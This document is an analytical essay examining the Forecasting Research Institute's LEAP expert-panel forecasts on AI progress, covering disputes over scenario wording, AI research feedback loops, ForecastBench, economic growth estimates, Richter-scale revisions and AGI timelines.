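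Two other panelists both expected AI to handle work that takes people weeks or months by around 2030, but one called this moderate progress and the other called it rapid. Both cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a software task AI can complete. If panelists still interpret the descriptions this differently in 2030, the vote will partly reflect those interpretations.

The confusion also makes the groups harder to compare. If most people gave their own probabilities, superforecasters think rapid progress is less likely than experts do. If they answered the question as FRI wrote it, the two groups may disagree only about how the panel will vote. The public's 26% could also come from uncertainty, since a person with no idea how the vote will go might give each scenario a one-third chance. The public's forecasts about AI's weaknesses were similarly bunched together.

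### FRI's reply

FRI quickly accepted a smaller point from Bouchard, that it should always describe the chosen scenario as the one that "best matches" reality. Someone can choose "rapid" as the closest of the three without thinking that everything in its description has come true. FRI was slower to accept the objection about probabilities. One of the paper's authors, who was not speaking for FRI, at first defended the wording on the forum, and the team changed it after titotal contacted them. In the revised paper and announcement, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

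The team still defended the question itself. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so FRI couldn't score anyone's probability of "rapid progress", but it can count votes. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that the panel's judgement is more useful than any one member's. He imagined a panelist called Bob who will say "rapid" no matter what happens. Bob's opinion is worthless, but his forecast of his colleagues' answers could still be informative, and FRI can reward him for getting it right.

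titotal replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. A forecast that half the panel will choose "rapid" could come from someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks the panelists will answer at random. titotal's solution is to ask people for their own probability first, and then ask a question about the panel that FRI can score.

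There is a good case for letting the panel settle some questions, because no statistical agency will ever publish a figure for the general level of AI progress. But the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could ask for the probability that more than half the panel will choose "rapid", instead of the share that will. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 86% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. She should answer 35% if asked for the share, but 23% if asked about a majority, because she expects too few dissenters to change the result. The majority form works less well when the vote is likely to be close. FRI used it in the eighth wave, when it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

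In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people for their own probabilities of three scenarios nearly identical to LEAP's. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate and rapid progress combined, while LEAP's experts expected 72% of the panel to choose one of those two. The studies surveyed different people at different times, so the difference in wording may explain only part of this gap.

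Karger also objected to calling the error important, because the paper had five main findings and several pieces of evidence for each. titotal agreed that the error doesn't undermine the paper as a whole, but noted that only two to five of its 18 questions deal with AI progress in general, and many readers would care most about those.

### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard mainly objected to the scenarios. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 below one in a thousand. If the least ambitious option already includes household robots, panelists may assume a good deal of progress.

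As evidence, Bouchard cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst who thought a general-purpose robot for chores was about a decade away. These comparisons are loose, because the robots in the slow scenario work in only some homes, are slower than most people and sometimes need help, so they could arrive well before a reliable general one. Bouchard also cited a survey from 2020 and 2021 in which experts expected that within ten years machines would be able to take over 47% of the time spent washing dishes, which fits the slow scenario quite well.

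The author who replied on the forum pointed out that anyone expecting less progress than the slow scenario describes could still choose it as the best match. The author also reported that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived, which another reader found hard to believe. The team had tested a version of the question with a section on current capabilities, but a longer survey can also make answers worse.

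Some of this disagreement comes from combining software and robots in one scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the eighth wave reports that by May 2026 METR had found an AI model that succeeded on 80% of software tasks lasting about three hours. Models can handle longer tasks at a 50% success rate, so completing half of all eight-hour programming jobs no longer looked like a distant goal. However, this result doesn't show that robots are any closer to being able to load a dishwasher.

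Bouchard is right that "slow" is a misleading name. Murphy and colleagues' summary described the scenario as progress levelling off near where it was in 2025, which doesn't fit the robots in the scenario. The 28% for "slow" therefore combines expected votes from people who will have seen modest progress and people who will have seen almost none.

### The comparison with company leaders

Murphy and colleagues used the scenario question as part of the evidence for one of their five main findings, that the median expert expects much slower progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do. They quoted these predictions, along with Dario Amodei's warning about unemployment.

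| Source | Date | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI and Tesla) | December 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and almost certainly smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | January 2025 | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
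| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by 2027 |
| Elon Musk | August 2025 | Agreed that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | August 2025 | AGI in perhaps five to ten years, with effects ten times those of the Industrial Revolution |

They summarised these as predictions of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, but Hassabis's range starts in about 2030. An expert who agreed with him could reasonably think rapid progress by the end of 2030 was unlikely.

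For the other leaders, the wording of the scenario question can't explain the gap. About nine in ten experts gave an answer of 50% or less. An expert who agreed with Amodei and gave the rapid scenario an 80% chance would answer that low only if they expected no more than about 62% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it came. It is hard to believe that many of the experts agreed with Amodei but expected so many of their colleagues to miss it.

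The objection about robots is stronger, because someone could expect AI to beat people at all desk work by 2030 and still choose "moderate". But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave, it left out physical work, and the experts' median date was still 2050, assuming AGI comes this century.

Murphy and colleagues also cited the forecast that white-collar jobs will grow by 2% by the end of 2030. FRI used only six occupations to measure these jobs, including lawyers, architects and financial managers, and over a third of the workers are software developers. The forecast conflicts with Musk's prediction about jobs, but it is weak evidence of how capable experts expect AI to be. In the study by Karger and colleagues, economists expected that even in the rapid scenario, 55% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% now, with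 AI causing only about half of the fall. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei about AI's abilities and still expect white-collar jobs to grow through 2030.

The last piece of evidence was the 20% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Murphy and colleagues admit they aren't sure what Amodei's predictions imply here. Matching the best mathematicians wouldn't guarantee a solution, since they have worked on these problems for decades.

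Another first-wave question is more useful for comparison with Hassabis. FRI asked directly for the probability that AI's effect on society by 2040 would reach each level of American forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. On average, experts gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. Hassabis expects an effect ten times larger than the Industrial Revolution's, though he didn't say by when.

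The finding therefore holds for Musk, Amodei and Altman, and has some support in Hassabis's case. The 23% is a poor measure of the gap's size, and the gap doesn't show who is right. The comparison is also between the middle of a large group and a few people known for bold predictions. A tenth of the experts expected at least half the panel to choose "rapid", so some may share the leaders' views.

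## Waves 4 to 7: AI research, security, the economy and robotics

People who expect human-level AI within a few years often argue that AI systems will help build their own successors. FRI made this idea the theme of its fourth wave, in late 2025. Three more waves followed before the eighth opened in April 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the eighth wave lists the themes of recent waves as robotics, the economic effects of AI, security and geopolitics, and AI research and development. AI research was the theme of the fourth wave, so the list seems to run from newest to oldest, and the table is based on that assumption.

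| Wave | Theme | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | AI research and development | Survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025 |
| 5 | Security and geopolitics | Results published on 23 February 2026 |
| 6 | Economic effects | Before 20 April 2026 |
| 7 | Robotics | Before 20 April 2026 |

FRI matched 264 experts and superforecasters between the first wave and the eighth, so at least that many stayed on the panel throughout this period. The panel was probably larger, since this count leaves out anyone who joined late or missed the eighth wave.

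Giving robotics its own wave makes sense after the trouble with the "rapid progress" question, which had combined robots and software.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Researchers improve AI models by thinking of changes, writing code to try them and running experiments to see which work. If an AI system can do some of this work, the next model arrives sooner. That model is better at the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. The Forecasting Research Institute says it designed the fourth wave's questions to get forecasts about this feedback loop, which some experts expect to produce an explosion of AI capabilities.

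Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a new generation of AI, and each generation helps enough to cut the time for the next by a fifth. The generations then take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on. The total time never exceeds 60 months, however many generations there are, which is why people call this an explosion. But suppose each generation also takes 25% more work than the one before, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. The next generation then takes 12 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 12 months, and so does every later one, even though AI is helping just as much as before.

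The loop may also speed up only part of the work. If writing code takes 40% of the time needed to build a model, and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job still takes 64% as long as before. Researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Someone could therefore expect AI to become an excellent programmer and still doubt that an explosion will follow.

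### Coding

FRI asked panelists to predict the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems. FRI considers hard coding tasks a useful sign of how much AI could contribute to AI research. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

These percentages represent very few problems. A commenter on FRI's summary pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems when FRI asked the question, and that the best models had each solved one. The median expert therefore expected the best model to solve about two problems in 2026 and five by 2030.

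With so few problems, luck has a large effect on the score. A model that can solve 14% of problems like these would get at least five out of 15 right about 5% of the time. If ten such models each tried a different set of 15, the chance that at least one got five or more would be about 39%. The chance would be lower if several models tried the same set, because they would tend to fail on the same problems. But FRI asks about the best score and the site keeps changing its problems, so each new model and each new set adds another chance of a lucky result.

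Even a forecaster who expected slow progress therefore had good reason to go well above 14% for 2026, and a model did score 33% soon after the survey closed. The median expert should still have forecast a higher score, because the rule about the best score was part of the question. But a missed forecast here is weaker evidence of what forecasters believe about AI than it would be on a test with hundreds of problems.

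### Hiring and company values

If AI can do the work of junior programmers, technology companies may stop hiring them. FRI asked what share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies would have no more than a year's experience. The share was 7% at the time of the survey, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected it to stay near 7% through 2040.

Some panelists blamed AI. One thought that companies could use outside contractors and AI tools to shift their workforce towards mid-level employees. Others thought the state of the economy would matter more than AI. The forecast doesn't show which view the median expert holds, because a flat line fits both. It also covers only the share of hires who are beginners, which would stay the same if a company halved its hiring at every level.

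FRI also asked about the top AI companies' value per employee. This was $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, and the median expert expects it to reach $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. That is growth of about 7% a year until 2030 and 5% a year afterwards. An expert who expected AI to take over much of the companies' own research by 2030 might forecast faster growth in the 2030s than in the 2020s.

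However, a company's value depends on what investors expect it to earn. If they already expected in 2025 that AI would one day do most of the work, share prices would have reflected this, and the value per employee might barely rise when it happened. The ratio can also fall because a bubble bursts, even if AI keeps improving. The median expert's middle range for 2026 was $13 million to $21 million. The top of that range was above the same expert's central forecast for 2030, so much of the uncertainty seems to be about the stock market.

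FRI also asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would first report valuations of $10 billion or more each, in 2025 dollars. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

A company that just met this standard with five employees would be worth $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the figure for the top AI companies in 2025. FRI mentions two public predictions for comparison. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that ten-person companies worth $1 billion ($100 million per person) would come "pretty soon". The economist Tyler Cowen expected companies of that value run by two or three people (roughly $300 million to $500 million per person) within about two and a half years. Experts could agree with both men and still expect that no company will meet FRI's much higher standard until the 2030s.

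The two sets of forecasts about company value can be reconciled. Experts can expect a few extraordinary companies while expecting established ones to change slowly, since OpenAI or Google would have to lay off nearly everyone to reach $2 billion per employee. The question also counts only full-time employees, so a company could meet the standard by paying contractors to do most of its work, which would show little about AI.

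### Data centres

More computing power would let AI companies run more experiments, which matters if research is held up by waiting for them. FRI asked about the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, which it defines as having a capacity of 100 megawatts. One of these uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that hyperscale data centres had 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and the median expert expects 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

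This means growth of about 17% a year. It would add 56 gigawatts, equal to 560 data centres of the minimum size. Computing power should grow faster than 17% a year, because new chips do more calculations with the same electricity. The forecast is close to the IEA's projection of 62 to 108 gigawatts. If panelists saw that range before they answered, anchoring may explain part of the match.

### Experts and superforecasters in the fourth wave

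The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in this wave, as in 2025, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, and experts tended to expect more progress where the two groups disagreed.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre capacity at the end of 2030 | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |
| Year by which three tiny companies have a 50% chance of reaching $10 billion each | 2032 | 2033 |
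| Share of new hires with up to a year's experience, end of 2040 | 7.8% | 10% |

These gaps are small. The difference on data centres in 2030 was not statistically significant, and the superforecasters' 86 gigawatts is almost exactly in the middle of the IEA's range. A one-year difference on the tiny companies is also minor for an event most people thought was several years away.

The difference on hiring is proportionally larger. Superforecasters expected the share of beginners to recover more than a third of what it had lost since 2023, while experts expected it to recover a tenth. This may be because superforecasters generally expect unusual figures to move back towards their past level. They may also expect AI to replace fewer junior staff, but this is hard to tell because the question depends so much on the economy.

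Superforecasters are usually a little more cautious than experts as a group, but some of them expected much faster progress in coding than the typical expert did. A quarter of superforecasters predicted that AI would score at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030, nearly double the median expert's forecast of 33%.

The public expected slightly less data centre capacity than the other groups (83 gigawatts) but expected the tiny companies soonest, by 2031. They may have heard more about spectacular start-ups than about electricity supply.

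Panelists with opposite views can also give similar forecasts. Some attributed high company values and the construction of data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to bring companies far more revenue without more staff. A panelist from each group could give the same forecast for 2026 but expect very different things after that.

### When AI will beat the superforecasters

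In the fifth wave, superforecasters predicted when AI would outperform superforecasters. The question used ForecastBench, FRI's test of how accurately AI systems forecast real events. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the test uses questions that resolve between a week and ten years later. Some are about standard data series such as interest rates, and others, called "market" questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. FRI compares the AI systems with a group of superforecasters who answered a set of questions in 2024.

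The median superforecaster expected AI to beat that baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters expected the fastest progress here, which reverses the usual pattern. Their early date is striking because they might have been expected to resist the idea that a machine would soon match their own skill.

FRI called superforecasters the "most bullish" group in its short summary of these results. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* calls this misleading, because many of the people who gave early dates also thought that beating the baseline wouldn't mean much. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has an interest in playing down AI's ability. But it quotes these doubts from FRI's own full report.

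AI systems now answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024. Comparing their Brier scores directly would be unfair if the new questions were easier, so FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on questions where a typical forecaster scored 0.20, and an AI system later scored 0.09 on questions where a typical forecaster would score 0.12. The AI has the better raw score, since lower is better, but the superforecasters beat the typical score by 0.10 and the AI beat it by only 0.03. The adjustment accounts for the difference in difficulty, though it adds uncertainty because FRI has to estimate how hard each question was.

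Another concern is that many questions are about the weather, sport and financial data. An AI system can do well on these by having better access to data, without showing the judgement needed to forecast a war or an election.

Panelists also pointed out that FRI tests several AI systems every two weeks. "Given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance," one of them wrote. If FRI tested ten systems each time, each had a 1% chance of beating the baseline by luck, and the results were independent, the probability that at least one would do so within a year would be about 93%. The true probability would be much lower because the same systems come back and face many of the same questions, so the results aren't independent. But the AI systems still get repeated chances to beat the baseline by luck, while the superforecasters' score is fixed.

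One superforecaster, however, thought the test would be hard to beat. They expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" because AI would need excellent calibration and would have to know when not to be confident. When Good Judgment wrote its reply, superforecasters still led the overall ranking. On market questions, where lower scores are better, they scored 0.40 and the best AI system scored 0.59. Good Judgment describes the superforecasters as almost 50% more accurate, which is the more flattering comparison and reflects that the AI's score was 48% higher. Measured against the AI's score, theirs was 32% lower.

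Warren Hatch, Good Judgment's chief executive, argues that people will keep an advantage when data is scarce and conditions are changing, because machines look backwards "by definition". This argument is weak because human forecasters also have to learn from the past. His conclusion depends on whether people generalise better than machines from a few loosely similar cases, and only results on questions of that kind can show whether they do.

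Good Judgment is right that an early date for ForecastBench is not a prediction that AI will soon replace superforecasters. Superforecasters may have given a date two years earlier than experts partly because they know the test better, including the features that help AI. Even so, theirs was the earliest date for the event FRI asked about, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the best models were approaching superforecasters' accuracy.

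### What economists expect

While these waves were running, Karger and colleagues conducted their separate survey of the economic effects of AI, from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. They surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The 52 AI experts are a narrower group than LEAP's experts, who also include academic computer scientists.

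Karger and colleagues report that the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Forecasts from government agencies and private companies are typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. After 25 years, an economy growing at 2.5% would be about 13% larger than one growing at 2.0%.

Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen in each of their three scenarios for AI progress. A post on an investment blog, *How fast is AI going to develop?*, summarises the answers about growth.

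| AI progress by 2030 | Expected effect on economic growth |
|---|---|
| Slow | Almost none |
| Moderate | An extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year |
| Rapid | Growth of up to about 4% a year |

Nearly all the extra growth therefore comes from the rapid scenario, so people who are sure that AI progress won't be rapid have little reason to expect faster growth. A rough check starts with growth of 2.0% and weights each scenario by the share of votes that LEAP's experts expected it to get (28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid). The moderate scenario adds about 0.07 percentage points and the rapid one about 0.46, for a total of 2.53%. This is close to the 2.5% that people gave directly, although the calculation mixes two surveys and the forecasts may not cover exactly the same years.

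Growth of 4% may seem low for the rapid scenario, since the United States grew at about that rate in the 1950s and 1960s. The coding example helps explain it. If AI greatly speeds up some work but people still have to build the factories, get the permits and run the trials, those slower steps limit how fast the whole economy can grow, even if AI's abilities improve very quickly.

Experts expected larger effects on work. Karger and colleagues report that in the rapid scenario, AI accounts for half of the forecast fall in labour force participation by 2050, or around 10 million lost jobs.

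These central forecasts don't show how much forecasters disagree. The investment blog describes "enormous disagreement" among people who expect rapid progress. Some think AI would become a dominant force throughout the economy, while others expect only a limited effect. Disagreement about AI's economic effect can matter more than disagreement about how fast AI improves. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect 2% growth otherwise, but one expects 3% growth in the rapid scenario and the other expects 8%. Their overall forecasts are 2.25% and 3.5%. If the first economist doubled the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the overall forecast would rise only to 2.5%.

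The forecasters in this study gave slower AI progress a higher probability than the AI experts and the public did, although the blog describes the groups' answers as fairly similar. LEAP's groups were in the same order on its scenario question, but that question asked about votes, whereas Karger and colleagues asked for people's own probabilities. Their result therefore supports the idea that superforecasters are more sceptical about progress itself. The support is limited because, with 52 AI experts and 38 forecasters, only a fairly large difference would be statistically significant.

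The AI experts were also more optimistic than the other groups about how much AI would increase productivity and growth. The blog suggests this may be partly because they benefit when people believe in AI. They may also know more about what the technology can do, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Economists know more about how long past technologies took to raise productivity. The forecast depends on both kinds of knowledge, so neither group is clearly the better authority.

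## Wave 8: the first repeated question and the AGI forecasts

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published its main results on 2 June. Most of the questions were about how capable AI will become over the coming decades and how it will affect society. One repeated a question the panel had answered nine months earlier, in the summer of 2025, about how much AI will have affected human society by the end of 2040.

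### The Technological Richter Scale

Panelists answer that question on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so the effect at each level is many times larger than at the level below. LEAP uses levels 5 to 10.

| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
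| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans |

The levels measure the size of the effect, not whether it is good or bad. A panelist who expects AI to cure every disease and one who expects it to destroy civilisation could both choose Level 10.

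Each panelist divides 100% among the six levels. FRI considers the question inherently subjective and will never settle it, so nobody can win an accuracy prize for it.

In the first wave, experts put the most probability on Level 8 and the public leaned towards Level 7, with superforecasters in between. In the rationales that Murphy and colleagues analysed, panelists already disagreed about where AI stood in 2025. Most of those with high forecasts thought AI had passed Levels 5 and 6, and many put it at Level 7. Those with low forecasts often put it at Level 5 or 6, and one called AI an extension of the internet. People who start from different levels can give different forecasts for 2040 even if they expect the same amount of further change.

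Panelists also disagreed about how quickly AI would spread. Those with high forecasts pointed out that people had adopted it much faster than earlier technologies. One with a low forecast replied that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics and computers took about 25 years to have their effect. Another expected bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy to hold AI back, comparing them to a blockage in the Suez Canal, which costs more when there are more ships.

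### From six probabilities to one number

To compare the two rounds, FRI turned each person's six probabilities into a single expected level by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. In the eighth wave, experts on average gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, leaving 30% for the three lower levels. The table divides this 30% using invented figures, chosen so that the expected level matches the experts' published average.

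| Level | Probability | Level × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.10 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.36 |
| 7 | 22% | 1.54 |
| 8 | 35% | 2.80 |
| 9 | 24% | 2.16 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.10 |
| Total | 100% | 8.06 |

The expected level also equals 5 plus the sum of the probabilities of reaching at least Level 6, at least Level 7, and so on up to Level 10. In this example those probabilities are 98%, 92%, 70%, 35% and 11%, which add up to 3.06, so the expected level is 8.06. A rise of 0.20 in the expected level therefore means that the five probabilities rose by 20 percentage points in total, or four points each on average.

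### What changed in nine months

The Forecasting Research Institute compared only people who had answered in both waves, 264 of whom were experts or superforecasters.

| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. In the eighth wave, superforecasters gave 34% to Level 8, 23% to Level 9 and 8.5% to Level 10. These forecasts were very close to the experts'.

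The expected level stayed within one level of the earlier answer for 74% of participants, rose by more than one level for 15%, and fell by more than one for 11%. It is unclear from FRI's summary whether these percentages include the public. If they cover only the 264 experts and superforecasters, that is about 40 people up and about 29 down.

FRI also looked at which level each person considered most likely. The share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025, with 38%, to "technology of the century" in 2026, with 43%.

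These shifts sound more dramatic than the averages, partly because a modal level can change when the underlying forecast barely moves. Someone who gives 35% to Level 7 and 34% to Level 8 would switch by moving one percentage point from Level 7 to Level 8. Some of the experts who moved to Level 8 may also have come down from Level 9.

### Whether the rise is real

Because FRI compared the same people, the rise can't come from enthusiasts joining the panel or sceptics leaving it. But those who stayed may have raised their forecasts more than the others would have. The 264 people are about two thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters whom Murphy and colleagues reported. If the same proportion holds for experts alone, the missing third would have had to lower their forecasts by about 0.40 to cancel the others' rise of 0.20, which seems unlikely.

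Some of the individual changes are probably regression to the mean. A panelist whose settled view is about Level 8 might answer 7.4 one day and 8.3 another. Whatever has happened in AI, people who gave unusually low answers the first time will therefore tend to give higher ones the second time, and people who gave unusually high answers will tend to give lower ones, so the group's average should hardly change. The public started lowest but rose the least, whereas it should have risen the most if low starting points had raised the groups' averages.

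Luck is a poor explanation for either group's rise, since a rough calculation puts both at about three times the change that chance would typically produce. If about a quarter of people move by more than one level and the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. FRI's percentages for another question in this wave fit a group of 53 superforecasters, so the matched sample probably had about 50 of them and a little over 210 experts. With groups of that size, chance would typically move the experts' average by about 0.06 levels and the superforecasters' by about 0.13.

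There is good evidence that both groups moved up, but only suggestive evidence that the gap between them narrowed. The superforecasters moved up by 0.19 more than the experts, and chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.14. If both groups had really moved by the same amount, a difference of 0.19 or more would still occur nearly one time in five.

The size of the rise is also hard to interpret, because an expected level treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose each level means ten times the impact of the one below. A forecaster who is certain of Level 8 and one who gives even chances to Levels 7 and 9 both have an expected level of 8.0, but the second expects about five times as much impact on average. With steps of that size, about 80% of the impact that experts expect would come from the 11% they give to Level 10. How close the superforecasters' views are to the experts'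 would then depend mostly on how each group thinks about the rise of humans.

The direction of the change depends less on how the levels are numbered. If the probability of reaching a given level or higher rose for every level, any numbering that keeps the levels in order would show a rise. Among experts, the combined probability of Levels 9 and 10 did rise, from 32% to 35%, although those figures don't come from exactly the same people.

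### Why one rise doesn't prove the earlier forecasts wrong

Panelists raised their forecasts, but that alone doesn't show that their 2025 forecasts were too low. Good forecasters change their minds whenever they get important news, though they should not be able to predict, on average, which way they will change them.

Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gives AI a 32% chance of reaching Level 9 or higher. She thinks there is a 40% chance that progress over the next nine months will be impressive, which would raise her forecast to 44%, and a 60% chance that it will be disappointing, which would lower her forecast to 24%. Her average future forecast is 0.4 × 44% + 0.6 × 24% = 32%, the same as her current forecast.

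If the average had come to 35%, she would have had reason to say 35% straight away. Suppose that her forecasts for events she calls 32% likely rise to 35% on average over the following months, and that these later forecasts are well calibrated. Then those events happen about 35% of the time, so her original 32% was too low. A well-calibrated forecaster's successive forecasts of one event should form a martingale, a series with no predictable drift.

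In the example, impressive progress would raise her forecast by 12 percentage points even though she had made no mistake. So we can't tell from one rise whether a forecaster had been too cautious or had made a reasonable forecast and then seen impressive progress.

Having 264 forecasters helps only so much, because they all lived through the same nine months. If new AI models were better than most people expected, nearly everyone had a reason to move their forecasts up at once. The calculation about luck shows that the panelists changed their minds, but not that their earlier forecasts were wrong. On that question, their shared revision counts as little more than one piece of evidence.

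Several rounds would be more informative. If rises and falls were equally likely and each period brought unrelated news, five rises in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. Even then, the size of the changes would matter. A forecaster might reasonably expect a 90% chance of a rise of 0.1 and a 10% chance of a setback that lowers her forecast by 0.9. Her average change would be zero, but her forecast would still rise nine times out of ten.

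Because FRI will never resolve this question, the best evidence on whether the 2025 forecasts were too low must come from other questions. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. This fits the large rise in superforecasters' forecasts but not the public's forecasts, which hardly changed, perhaps because many people had not followed the progress they had underestimated.

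His findings make it more plausible that the 2025 forecasts were too low. They aren't conclusive for this question, because society in 2040 depends on much more than the speed of AI progress up to 2026. The bottlenecks some panelists worried about could still exist.

### When the panel expects AGI

The eighth wave was also the first in which the Forecasting Research Institute reported dates for AGI. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this will happen, assuming that it does. The system must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

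- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten colleagues, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. It must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes the first condition demanding. A system that outperformed top accountants, lawyers and programmers but was only as good as an average psychotherapist would not qualify. The second condition is fairly generous. If a professional costs $60 an hour, AGI could cost $300 for the same work and still qualify, even though an employer would lose money by switching. The first wave's scenarios were stricter about cost, allowing no more than the professional's own pay.

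A footnote in FRI's summary gives a different definition, a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This requires more skill, since the best person in a field is well above the 90th percentile. But it sets no limit on cost, and a system could meet it while failing in a few occupations. FRI presents the forecasts under the two-part definition, so that is the one to use when quoting them.

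| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year with a 25% chance, if it happens | 2039 | – |
| Year with a 50% chance, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year with a 75% chance, if it happens | 2065 | – |

The dates are easy to misquote because they are conditional on AGI arriving this century. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. These figures are approximate because each median may come from a different expert.

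The experts give AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, but on average they give a 35% chance to AI reaching Level 9 or 10 by the end of 2040. So they seem to think AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution before most of the panel agrees that it can do every desk job.

The vote adds some uncertainty because forecasters have to predict the panelists' judgment as well as AI progress, as titotal pointed out about the "rapid progress" question. Most of the panelists who would vote on this question are unknown, because FRI has committed to running LEAP for three years and the median date is decades away.

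FRI also asked when the "rapid progress" scenario will arrive and what will enable or block AGI by 2040. Its summary gives no figures for these questions. The timing question should be easier to interpret than the original version, since a date is clearer than a share of future votes.

### Other forecasts of AGI

Other groups have given much earlier dates, though for different milestones. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was October 2032 as of July 2026. That question requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car and do very well on two sets of test problems. These requirements include some robotics, which LEAP leaves out, but a system could meet them all and still be worse at legal work than most lawyers.

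In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, the research project led by Katja Grace, asked machine-learning researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave this an even chance by 2047. That is slightly earlier than the LEAP date, even though this milestone is harder because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The wording of the questions could explain the difference. In the same survey, AI Impacts also asked about the full automation of every occupation, and the date for an even chance was 2116. LEAP's definition also refers to occupations, which may lead panelists to picture the ones that are hardest to automate.

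The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Epoch AI reports that among people who entered a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025 and also answered the question about machines doing every task, half expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Most had worked on or studied AI, though usually for no more than five years. People who enter a contest about AI may well be more excited about it than the people FRI found through lists of economists and think-tank staff.

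### The length of task that AI can complete

The eighth wave had two questions about METR's time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest horizon by the end of 2026, and for the year in which a model would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more.

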